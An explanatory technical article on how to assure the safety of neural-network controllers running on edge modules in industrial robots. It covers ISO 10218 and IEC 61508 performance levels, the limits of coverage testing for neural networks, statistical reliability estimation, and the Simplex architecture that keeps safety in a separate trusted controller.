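# Assuring learned controllers that run on edge modules inside industrial robots

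## What runs inside the robot and what keeps people safe

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled arm with three or more axes that its owner can reprogram for different tasks, such as welding, painting or loading machines. For decades, programmers taught these arms a list of positions to repeat, which works as long as the parts always arrive in the same place. Robot makers have begun to offer controllers that also run learned models, which are neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. With a camera and a learned model, an arm can pick parts out of a heap that looks different every time.

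It is hard to show that such an arm is safe to stand next to, because nobody can list all the heaps the camera might see, and nobody wrote down what the model should do with each one. Any argument for the arm's safety has to start from what the model controls and what it doesn't.

### One cycle of a bin-picking arm

One example is an arm that picks mixed parts from a bin beside a worker and moves at up to 1 m/s. A learned model runs on an edge module, a small computer with an AI accelerator inside the robot's control cabinet. The model outputs a new motion target every 50 ms, or 72,000 an hour. At full speed, the gripper travels 5 cm between targets.

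At the start of each cycle, the camera takes an image of the bin and sends it to the edge module. The module runs the model once on that image (engineers call one run an inference). The model outputs the arm's next motion target, which is either a position and orientation for the gripper or a set of joint angles. Ordinary software around the model converts this output into a form the robot accepts. The model and that software together are the learned controller.

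The target then goes to the motion controller, a conventional program that computes a smooth path from the arm's current position, keeps each joint within its limits, and divides the path into steps typically a few milliseconds apart. Servo drives, the power electronics for the motors, regulate the current so that each joint follows those steps. Encoders on the motors send the actual joint angles back, and by then the next image is already being sent.

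The worker's protection comes from the safety controller, which is separate from this chain and has its own hardware, software, inputs and line to the drives. Its inputs are an emergency stop button, the joint encoders and, in this cell, a laser scanner that monitors the floor around the arm. When the scanner detects a person too close, the safety controller stops the arm, whatever target the learned controller has just sent. It can also hold the arm below a set speed or inside a set volume, but it can't improve a target. If the model sends the gripper toward the wrong part, or toward the worker's side of the table at a permitted speed, the safety controller does nothing until the arm crosses one of its limits.

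The Japanese robot maker Yaskawa sells a machine with this layout called MOTOMAN NEXT. According to Yaskawa's brochure, *The All-In-One Solution for Adaptive Robotic Automation*, the cabinet holds a robot control unit, which runs the motion software, and an autonomous control unit, which runs the services for machine vision, path planning, force control and AI. The autonomous unit has an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX module with an eight-core processor, a 1,024-core graphics processor and 16 GB of memory. The two units exchange messages over gRPC, a general-purpose protocol that lets one program call another. Yaskawa draws the safety block next to the motion software and apart from the AI services, and labels it "MSU / FSU". This probably stands for machine safety unit and functional safety unit, since Yaskawa's web page for the controller, *YNX1000*, lists "modular machine and functional safety"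 among its features.

Customers can write their own programs for Yaskawa's autonomous unit in C++ or Python. This matters for any safety argument because the software that requests motion may come from a company Yaskawa has never dealt with. The timing of the AI service matters too. In the brochure's sample application, it runs between movements. The arm goes to a point, the service analyses the scene, and a separate path planner works out the next trajectory. The bin-picking arm is more demanding because its model supplies targets while the arm is moving.

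### How far robot makers have got

On 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that four large robot makers, FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA, were integrating Jetson modules into their controllers for real-time inference. NVIDIA put their combined installed base at more than two million robots. That figure covers arms already in factories, whether or not they contain a Jetson.

The makers were more cautious in their own statements, and NVIDIA's sentence is best read as describing one product and several plans. A week earlier, ABB Robotics (2026) had written that it was "assessing the potential to integrate" Jetson into its OmniCore controller. FANUC (2026) said it would use Jetson edge modules within its robot portfolio, but did not say they would go into the controller. It did describe a streaming interface for adjusting the arm's path while it moves, which is the sort of connection needed to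 send a target every 50 ms. NVIDIA gave no details for KUKA. Yaskawa has a product that customers can order, though the Jetson unit is an optional add-on.

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light arms for work near people, has taken a different approach. It first sold a developer kit, the AI Accelerator, which runs on a Jetson AGX Orin. According to Plastics Technology's *AI-Powered Cobot Application Development*, the kit came with demonstration programs for object detection, pose estimation and path planning. In September 2026 the company launched its Gen 7 platform with a new controller, the CB7 Core, which has 40% more computing power than its predecessors (Universal Robots, 2026). According to the launch release, edge AI still ran on industrial PCs and other external processors.

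That changed in November, when Inbolt (2026), a vision software company, announced that its Inbolt Standard program runs on the CB7 Core itself. Wessling (2026), in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller*, reported that this removes the separate industrial PC, and that Inbolt is among the first partners to run an AI application on the controller. A camera on the robot's wrist recognises a part from its design file and locates it, and the software then shifts the taught path to match. The program covers parts that arrive in a repeatable orientation, so a bin of mixed parts is outside its range. It is also slower than the example requires. At a Stellantis engine-tightening station that already used Inbolt's guidance, image processing took half a second per engine, which is ten cycles of the bin-picking arm. (Inbolt also credits its guidance with 91% fewer tightening failures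 there. The figure is the company's own, and it concerns quality, not injuries.)

### Three jobs for a learned model

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes protective functions work when needed, despite faults. Its basic unit is the safety function, a function whose failure directly raises the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near. Whether a learned model performs a safety function depends on its job.

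Inbolt's software uses a model to locate parts, and conventional software handles the motion. A mistake results in a missed pick, a dropped part or a gripper that hits the wall of the bin.

*Choosing motions* is the model's job in the bin-picking example. Its output is the movement, so a mistake can send the arm anywhere within its reach. Commercial work on this job seems to be at an earlier stage. In March 2026, Universal Robots (2026) introduced its AI Trainer, developed with the data company Scale AI, for training models by imitation. Automation World's *Universal Robots and Scale AI Launch Robot AI Trainer* reports that a person guides the arm through a task while the system records motion, force and images. The recordings are used to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The launch implies that Universal Robots expects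 customers to deploy such models, but it doesn't show that they work on a production line.

*Detecting people* is different because the model's output decides whether the arm stops. If the model misses someone in the arm's path, the arm keeps moving. NVIDIA offers hardware with this use in mind. Its IGX Thor module combines AI computing with built-in functional safety hardware, and the accompanying Halos software can use cameras around the worksite to change what a robot does.

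Of these jobs, only detecting people is normally a safety function. A failure of the part finder does not increase the worker's risk of injury, provided that the scanner and the safety controller still work. The same is true of a failure in choosing motions if the cell's designer sets the safety controller's limits for the worst target that could arrive.

The word "normally" is needed because the answer depends on what the designer relies on for safety. If someone raises the arm's speed limit on the grounds that the model always keeps to the far side of the bin, the worker's safety depends on the model, which becomes part of a safety function that nobody has rated. Some product features can also be mistaken for protection for people. Yaskawa's path planner avoids obstacles that a 3D camera detects, and one Yaskawa arm has a camera at its base that can monitor the work area and react to obstacles.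 The brochure gives no safety rating for either feature, so an engineer can't count on them to protect people.

### How engineers grade a safety function

Machine builders rate safety functions on two scales. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, has performance levels (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, of which machine builders use the first three. Both scales depend partly on the dangerous failure rate (PFH), the average number of times per hour that the safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected.

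PL d and SIL 2 cover the same band, from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 covers both PL c, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, and PL b, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵.

A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running for a single arm. A thousand arms running around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would have about nine dangerous failures a year at 10⁻⁶ and about one at 10⁻⁷. A dangerous failure can injure someone only if the function is needed while it is out of order. Engineers call each occasion when the function is needed a demand.

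The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and because every part has to work, the parts' rates add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scanner beside the bin fails dangerously at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the stopping circuits in the drives at 3 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 7 × 10⁻⁷, within PL d. If a person detector that fails at 2 × 10⁻⁶ replaces the scanner, the sum rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the stop drops to PL c. Improving the other parts would not restore PL d, because the detector's rate alone is too high.

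ISO 13849 requires a suitable circuit structure as well as a low failure rate, and it sorts control circuits into categories by structure. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice means two independent channels. A category 2 circuit has one channel, which the system tests at intervals.

### What ISO 10218 requires of makers and integrators

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. The new edition, published in February 2025, is the first revision since 2011. It covers workplaces that are closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults.

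Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer. It treats the robot as partly completed machinery, an arm with its controls but no gripper or task. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that adds the gripper, the bin, the camera and the safeguards to turn the arm into a working cell. Because of this split, the standard avoids the term "collaborative robot". Whether people can safely share a space with the arm depends on the whole application, so only the application can qualify as collaborative.

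Part 1 lists the functions a robot may need: three kinds of stop (emergency, protective and normal), monitoring of speed limits and standstill, limits on stopping time and distance, and interlocks to prevent an unintended restart. It also lists the enabling function, which lets the arm move only while a person holds a switch in its middle position. For shared workspaces, it adds hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring (the arm must keep a protective distance from people), and power and force limiting (contact must stay below the threshold of injury). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the 2025 edition, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

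The level depends on the class of robot, as Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain. Class I is for weak machines: moving parts of at most 10 kg, a top speed of at most 250 mm/s and a force of at most 50 N, all measured at the arm's full capability and not at a limit set in software. Their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. The bin-picking arm reaches 1 m/s and therefore belongs to Class II, where a manufacturer has three options:

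- PL d with a category 3 structure
- SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, over a mission time of at least 20 years
- PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The last option, which is new, allows a category 2 structure if the failure rate is in the lower half of the PL d band. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two safety specialists at a maker of robot controls, raises the question of whether single-channel safety will spread to robots.

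For the complete cell, Part 2 assigns each safety function a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO committee, gives these examples:

| Safety function | Status | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
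| Enabling function | Conditional | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Speed stays at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level in the table, probably because it depends on someone noticing the danger and pressing a button, so it can only back up the functions that act by themselves. An integrator may depart from the defaults after a fuller risk assessment, with more paperwork. It is unclear how binding the list is. IBF Solutions calls the annex that contains it informative, while IDEC's *ISO 10218 updates* marks an annex on safety function performance as normative, which would make it a requirement.

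In the example cell, the stop that the scanner triggers has to reach PL d by default, and the integrator has to show that the whole chain does. The table of contents of Part 1 of the standard lists new clauses on cybersecurity but none on machine learning. A manufacturer can apparently meet Part 1 without any evidence about the learned model on the edge module, as long as the safety functions hold for every target the model might send.

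## How a fixed program is assured and what changes when behaviour is learned

If the safety functions have to hold for every target the model might send, the worker beside the bin depends on the program in the safety controller. A programmer wrote that program line by line, and its behaviour doesn't change in service. Engineers have a long-established method for assuring such programs, but it relies on things that a learned model lacks, as a small example will show.

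### Assuring a speed limiter

Suppose that the safety controller limits the arm's speed according to the laser scanner, which reports the distance to the nearest person in whole millimetres. Below 0.5 m the arm stops, below 1.1 m it slows down, and otherwise it runs as commanded. (The distances are only illustrative. An integrator would calculate them from the arm's stopping time and the speed at which people walk.)

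The work starts with a hazard analysis, before there is any code. A team lists the ways the cell could hurt someone and uses guidewords to ask how each function could go wrong. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), includes the guidewords "none", "too little", "too late" and "opposite". For the scanner, "none" could mean a broken cable, and "too late" could mean a reading that arrives after a second, by which time the arm could have moved a metre.

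From the analysis, the team writes requirements and gives the function a level, which is PL d in this cell:

- R1: at a distance below 500 mm, the arm stops.
- R2: at 500 mm or more but below 1,100 mm, the arm moves at no more than 250 mm/s.
- R3: at 1,100 mm or more, the arm may move as commanded.

In the design step, engineers choose the hardware, decide how its two channels check each other, and settle what the program receives when a signal is missing. Here the input routine supplies a distance of 0 whenever the scanner sends nothing, so a broken cable stops the arm. The program itself is then short:

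```
if d < 500:         stop
else if d < 1100:   limit speed to 250 mm/s
else:               run as commanded
```

Next, someone traces each line of code to a requirement, which exposes requirements that have no code and code that nobody asked for. A reviewer who didn't write the code also reads it, because reading can reveal faults that testing misses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that has a 16-bit counter and works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. If the limiter contained such a counter and ran every 10 ms, it would work for about 11 minutes. A ten-minute test would miss the fault, but a reviewer would see a counter that isn't in the requirements.

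Then come the tests. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that the tests have taken, and distances of 200, 800 and 2,000 mm are enough to reach 100% here. They aren't enough to show that the program is right. A programmer who typed 400 instead of 500 would pass all three. Testers therefore choose values on each side of every boundary:

| Distance (mm) | Correct result | Mistake that the test exposes |
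|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stop | Wrong handling of a missing signal |
| 499 | Stop | Stopping threshold too low |
| 500 | Slow | Stopping threshold too high, or "≤" typed for "<" |
| 1,099 | Slow | Slowing threshold too low |
| 1,100 | Run as commanded | Slowing threshold too high, or "≤" typed for "<" |
| The scanner's maximum | Run as commanded | A number too large for the variable that holds it |

These six tests cover every class of input. In the code, every distance from 0 to 499 passes the same comparison and leads to the same instruction, which doesn't use the distance again. A correct result at 499 therefore holds for the other 499 values, provided the reviewer has confirmed that no other line can interfere.

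### Why IEC 61508 gives only hardware a failure rate

None of these steps produces a failure rate for the program, and its omission from IEC 61508 was deliberate. The standard divides all failures into two kinds, random hardware failures and systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions in full. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because a component has degraded. Every other failure, including every software failure, is systematic, meaning that it follows deterministically from some cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the code. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it.

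The standard also gives a reason for treating random and systematic failures differently. Components wear out at different times, so a large number of relays will fail at a predictable rate even though nobody can say which will fail next. The events that trigger a systematic failure are hard to predict, so engineers can't accurately estimate how often it will happen. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety certification company exida, says the committee also had in mind that a design change could permanently fix a systematic failure. For example, correcting 400 to 500 in the limiter removes that mistake for good, but a replacement relay will wear out like the old one.

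Under IEC 61508, software gets a grade rather than a failure rate. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* explains that a developer who takes all the measures the standard requires against systematic errors at a given SIL earns a "systematic capability" from SC1 to SC4. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, describes this as a non-numerical quality and says that the standard deliberately ignores the probability of systematic failure. So when an engineer adds up hardware failure rates for the scanner, the safety controller and the drives, the total includes nothing for a wrong threshold in the limiter. The engineer is claiming that the development process has made such an error unlikely enough to leave out.

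A learned person detector may fail to detect someone in grey overalls even though nothing has worn out, and the same image would produce the same miss again. Under the definitions in IEC 61508, this is a systematic failure, so the defence against it is the process that worked for the limiter.

### Nobody tests every input of a fixed program

Engineers cannot test every possible input to an ordinary program or a neural network, so the number of inputs does not explain why the assurance process breaks down for neural networks. A program with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ cases, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for vision models, consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, which gives about 10^362,507 possible images.

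Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made this argument about a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, part of a computer his university had bought. At some tens of microseconds each, trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, yet every one had to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones a program would need. Dijkstra argued that as long as engineers treat the circuit as a black box, they can only test a sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. His solution was to take the circuit's internal structure into account. His remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence follows from this argument.

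The multiplier's specification gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, and R1 to R3 specify what the limiter must do. An engineer can also work out from each device's structure which inputs it treats alike. Six tests were enough because the specification and the structure were both known, even though a 32-bit distance has over four billion possible values.

### Which steps fail for a learned model

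The hazard analysis still works if a camera replaces the scanner and a learned model reports whether a person is within 1.1 m of the arm. IET suggests some extra prompts for the analysis, such as inaccurate prediction and distribution shift (a change in the situations in which the model operates).

The requirement is harder. Someone can write "the arm slows whenever a person is near" in a sentence, or in temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time:

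□(near ⇒ slow)

The square means "always" and the arrow means "implies". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a formula like this needs a labelling function. The function takes a state of the system and returns the basic statements that are true in it. If the state gives the positions of the person and the arm, deciding whether "near" is true is simple geometry. But the model receives pixels, and nobody knows how to specify which arrays of pixels show a person within 1.1 m. Such a rule would have to handle a forearm behind the rim of the bin, a worker reflected in a polished part, and a coat on a hook. The model's makers trained it to approximate this rule because they couldn't write it themselves.

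For a model that chooses motions, even the physical version of the requirement is incomplete. An engineer can forbid hitting the wall of the bin, for example, but can't specify the right movement for every possible heap. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building systems with machine learning, concludes that engineers may not even be able to define correctness for such a model, and recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component.

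Ordinary requirements are often incomplete too, so this difference is one of degree. The IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which seems complete but doesn't cover a broken light or a police officer waving the driver through. In conventional software, though, an engineer who discovers the omission can trace the wrong behaviour to a line of code and then to a requirement. In a neural network, the behaviour depends on millions of weights, none of which has its own requirement. The model's learned rules may not resemble the way people would describe the problem, which makes a missing case hard to identify.

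Tracing and branch coverage still work on the code that runs the network, but an engineer learns very little from them because the code is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and the behaviour comes from the weights. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute 100% of the code of every network tested, which would have completed testing by the standard used for the limiter.

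Many networks consist of units that pass on a value if it is positive and output zero otherwise, so each unit acts as a kind of branch. A thousand such units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of settings, and no combination corresponds to a recognisable situation such as "someone is crouching behind the bin". Mathematicians can reason about some of these sets of inputs without listing them, but a tester can't try one image of a crouching worker and conclude, as with the limiter, that the model handles all the others in the same way.

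Nor can the tester assume that similar images get the same answer. According to *Safety*, a model that recognises a stop sign may fail when the sign is slightly rotated, the light is poor or the camera is ageing. The property it lacks is called robustness:

for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε then f(x) = f(x′)

Here f is the model, d measures how different two inputs are, and ε is a small distance. A model that can give more than one answer cannot satisfy this condition everywhere, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two answers.

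The limiter doesn't satisfy it either, since its results differ at 499 mm and 500 mm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that digital systems in general behave discontinuously, so a validator can't assume that a program that works at two points also works between them. But the limiter changes its output at two distances, and both are given in R1 to R3. Nobody chose or has a list of the places where a neural network changes its answer, so a tester has no known boundaries to check on both sides.

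### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Researchers have looked for a substitute for branch coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* made the original proposal, neuron coverage, which is the share of the network's units that at least one test input activates. The ten random inputs that executed all of the code never activated more than 34% of the units, so *DeepXplore* argued that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough a test is. Neuron coverage also helped to produce more varied test inputs. Other researchers then proposed finer measures. One of these, DeepGauge, divides the range of values each unit produces during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

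These results show that high neuron coverage is harder to reach than high code coverage. They don't show that a well-covered network has fewer undiscovered faults, and most of the later evidence is against that claim. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with faults more directly. The researchers scored many subsets of test inputs on seven coverage measures (the original, four from DeepGauge and two based on how surprising an input is compared with the training data) and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of faults the subset revealed. They concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

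*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), a replication study, gives the idea slightly more support. Tests generated to raise coverage were less effective than tests generated from gradients, which show how to change an input to mislead the model most quickly. But retraining the model with the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage tests had found. Coverage may therefore lead testers to a different kind of defect, even if the score does not measure quality.

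By contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that inputs which activated more of a network's "critical pathway" failed more often. But that pathway consists of units that the paper's method had already marked as suspect. The result supports the method as a way to find the source of known failures. It doesn't help someone with a clean test report predict how many failures are still to come.

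I would expect neuron coverage to have this weakness, — the

 units that it counts, unlike the limiter's branches, have no requirements attached to them. Activating a unit shows that a test reached it, and leaves open whether the answer was right.

### Treating the inputs as the source of chance

Without a full specification or a usable structure, the model is a black box, and Dijkstra's alternative for black boxes was to test a sample. Testing a sample can't show that the model is always right, but it can support a claim about how often the model is wrong, if the tester defines "how often" exactly.

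It can still make sense to speak of the failure probability of a frozen model, one whose weights do not change in use, even though it usually gives the same output for the same input (hardware faults are one exception). *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains why for ordinary software. A program that fails on an input will always fail on it, but the arrival of that input may well be a matter of chance.

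Let F be the set of inputs on which the model fails. Nobody knows what F contains, but for a frozen model it is fixed. Let D be the operating distribution, meaning the situations that the robot meets in use, with the frequency of each. The failure probability is then the probability that an input x, drawn from D, falls in F:

p = P_D(x ∈ F)

Suppose that 0.1% of the people who enter the robot's zone are crouching, and that the detector misses half of them and nobody else. Then p is 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000. If the same arm is moved to a cell where people often crouch to clear a jammed conveyor, and 2% of those who enter are crouching, p rises to 1 in 100, even though the model and F are the same. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, noting that when people loosely speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

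The number of inputs in F matters much less than how likely they are to occur. Almost all of the 10^362,507 possible images are meaningless speckle that no camera in the cell will ever record. The model could be wrong about all of these without noticeably affecting p, while a mistake about one common type of overalls could make p unacceptable.

The same reasoning limits what bug-hunting can show. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, from City University in London, defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen test case. Sizes vary enormously, and in one set of systems that the guidelines cite, about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. A tester could remove many such faults and hardly change p. The guidelines recommend measuring reliability with tests drawn at random from D, because these find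 faults with a probability proportional to their size. A directed search guided by gradients or neuron coverage finds members of F but doesn't show how often the robot will meet them.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as one input. If each image counts, a camera that takes one every 50 ms supplies 20 inputs a second, and successive images look almost the same. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, found that the inputs that make ordinary programs fail form connected regions, which he called "blob" defects. When successive inputs are similar, a failure on one therefore makes a failure on the next more likely. If the detector misses a crouching worker in one image, it will probably miss the worker in the next. Counting 20 such images as 20 independent tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

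For a person detector, it makes more sense to let x be a whole demand, meaning everything the camera records while one person enters the zone. The City University guidelines allow this because their definition of an input case includes sequences of values. Defining x this way also links the failure probability to the hourly rates in the standards. If people enter ten times an hour, a detector that fails with probability p per demand fails about 10p times an hour, so p must be below 10⁻⁷ to keep the rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

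Since F is unknown, nobody can calculate p. Testers can only draw situations from D, count the failures and infer a limit that p is unlikely to exceed. The result is a claim such as "for entries drawn from D, p is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence". The claim needs a distribution to specify which cell it covers, a bound to compare with the required level, and a confidence level to allow for the chance that the testers drew a lucky sample. The bound and the confidence level together determine how many tests they need.

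### Models that use random numbers

Some models that choose motions have a second source of randomness. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. Given the same image of a bin twice, it can produce two different paths, and one may be safe while the other is not.

There is then no fixed set of failing images. Each image x has its own probability of failure, q(x), over the random noise, and the quantity to bound is the average of q(x) over the operating distribution:

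p = E_D[q(x)]

For a model without noise, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With noise, a single successful test on an image shows little about how often the model fails on that image. If 1 draw in 200 sends the gripper over the far edge of the bin, a single test will pass 99.5% of the time. Repeating the test gives a better estimate of q for that image but no information about other images. To estimate p, the tester has to draw a new situation and new noise each time.

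Computers normally produce such noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is reproducible. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) uses these generators to show that a program can be deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice. If the controller records the generator's starting value, an engineer can replay the exact movement that went wrong. A robot maker could also use the same noise for every image, which would make the policy a fixed function of its input again, but the test results would then apply only to that choice of noise.

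### The objection that none of this is new

Reliability theory has applied p = P_D(x ∈ F) to ordinary programs for decades. The City University guidelines call D the "operational profile", and Littlewood and Strigini insisted in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. The mathematics is the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the function.

Experts disagree about whether the statistical approach works for ordinary programs. An informative annex to IEC 61508-7 describes a statistical route for existing software, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, warns against using failure rates for software as engineers do for hardware. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) supports the approach but calls the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading.

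Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software, because it assumes that the probability of success is the same on every run. Their 16-bit counter breaks that assumption, and so does the calendar. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples don't meet the conditions for the model in the first place. (A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of success.)

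Ladkin's reply is mathematically correct, but it does not solve the practical problem that someone has to notice that the date matters before they can include it in x and sample over it. A frozen model that looks at one image at a time has no counter or calendar, so it avoids the simplest of these problems. It is more exposed to changes in its surroundings, because lighting, clothing and the shape of the parts all affect the pixels, and nobody can read the weights to find out which of these factors matter.

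Assurance of a learned model depends more on statistical testing. For the limiter, a statistical test would add to an argument that already rests on R1 to R3 and three lines of code. For the person detector, little of that argument exists. Judging the detector's tests also takes more work, because each one needs a separate record of where the person really was, for instance from a tracking system in the test cell, whereas the limiter's requirements give the right answer for any distance automatically. Recording the person's position is still easier than writing a rule for all images, and it makes testing possible without a complete specification.

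Daniels and Tudor point out that after any change to the software, the count of failure-free hours has to start again unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. For the limiter, an engineer can often do so by showing which branches a changed line affects. Retraining can alter every weight in a network at once, leaving no unchanged part to which the earlier results still apply.

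## The view that safety should rest outside the learned model

Retraining can invalidate every earlier test of a network, but that matters much less if nobody's safety depends on the network. If a separate safety controller keeps every motion the arm can make harmless, the learned model's errors can reduce production but not injure workers, however often they occur. Retraining may change the targets the model sends, but the controller applies the same limits to them, so the safety argument still holds. Engineers also don't have to specify the right movement for every heap of parts.

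Even if the model drove the gripper into the worker at every opportunity, the worker would be hurt only if the safety function that should stop the arm had failed dangerously. At PL d, that happens less than once in a million hours. By this rough arithmetic, the injury rate stays below that limit whatever the model does, provided that the safety function covers every way the arm can hurt someone and its own program has no systematic fault. A measured failure rate for the model might justify a lower figure, but the limit doesn't depend on one.

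### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had this idea long before robots ran neural networks. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture to let factories replace control software while the plant was running, even if the new software had bugs. A Simplex system has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple backup that engineers trust, and a switch that hands control to the backup while the backup can still recover the plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a demonstration in which audience members rewrote the software that balanced an inverted pendulum and added any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but couldn't degrade it.

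Sha explains the principle with two sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has proved the slow one correct but can't do the same for the fast one. The fast program runs first and can only rearrange the items. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

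Motion targets are harder to check than sorted lists, because nobody can say which target is the right one. Sha's solution is to check the state that a command leads to. Let R be the set of states (here, positions and speeds of the arm) from which the backup can still prevent an accident. In state x, the switch accepts a command u from the learned controller only if

every state that can follow x under u lies in R

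and otherwise the backup takes over. An arm that starts in R is still in R after every accepted command, so the backup can always rescue it. This reasoning makes no use of how the learned controller arrived at u.

Suppose the gripper must never cross a vertical plane between the bin and the worker, and the backup brakes the arm. At 1 m/s, the arm travels 0.10 m before the brakes act and 0.15 m while they stop it. It also travels 0.05 m between checks. The switch can therefore accept a target while the gripper is at least 0.30 m from the plane. At 0.29 m it has to brake immediately, because only 0.24 m would be left at the next check, and the arm needs 0.25 m to stop.

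The backup controller only has to maintain or recover safety, so it doesn't need to be good at picking parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is complex and highly optimised. A second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

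Most of the difficulty is in finding R. If the engineer's estimate of R is too small, the backup interrupts safe work, and if it is too large, the backup acts too late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues calculated a region from which the backup provably returns a rotating pendulum to balance. For a small rover, they instead set practical limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles, an approach they recommend when equations can't cover all the unsafe situations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that how engineers characterise R constrains the whole switching logic.

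The backup also has to work when the learned side fails. Sha requires proof that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the backup on one chip, separated by a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines). The network ran under Linux, whose timing is hard to predict, and the monitor could switch to the backup when an output was late or wrong. Isolation is easier to demonstrate in an industrial robot with a separate safety controller, because the edge module and the safety controller don't share a processor.

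### Limits on speed, force and position

On an industrial arm, the trusted side is usually the safety controller's limits on speed and position. Mechanical stops on the robot's axes can enforce a position limit without any software, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out.

Force limits are more complicated because the harm depends on where and how the arm hits someone. For power and force limiting, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) capped the arm's kinetic energy at 0.265 J for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 J for a hand that the gripper could clamp against something, and 0.001 J for a fork near an eye.

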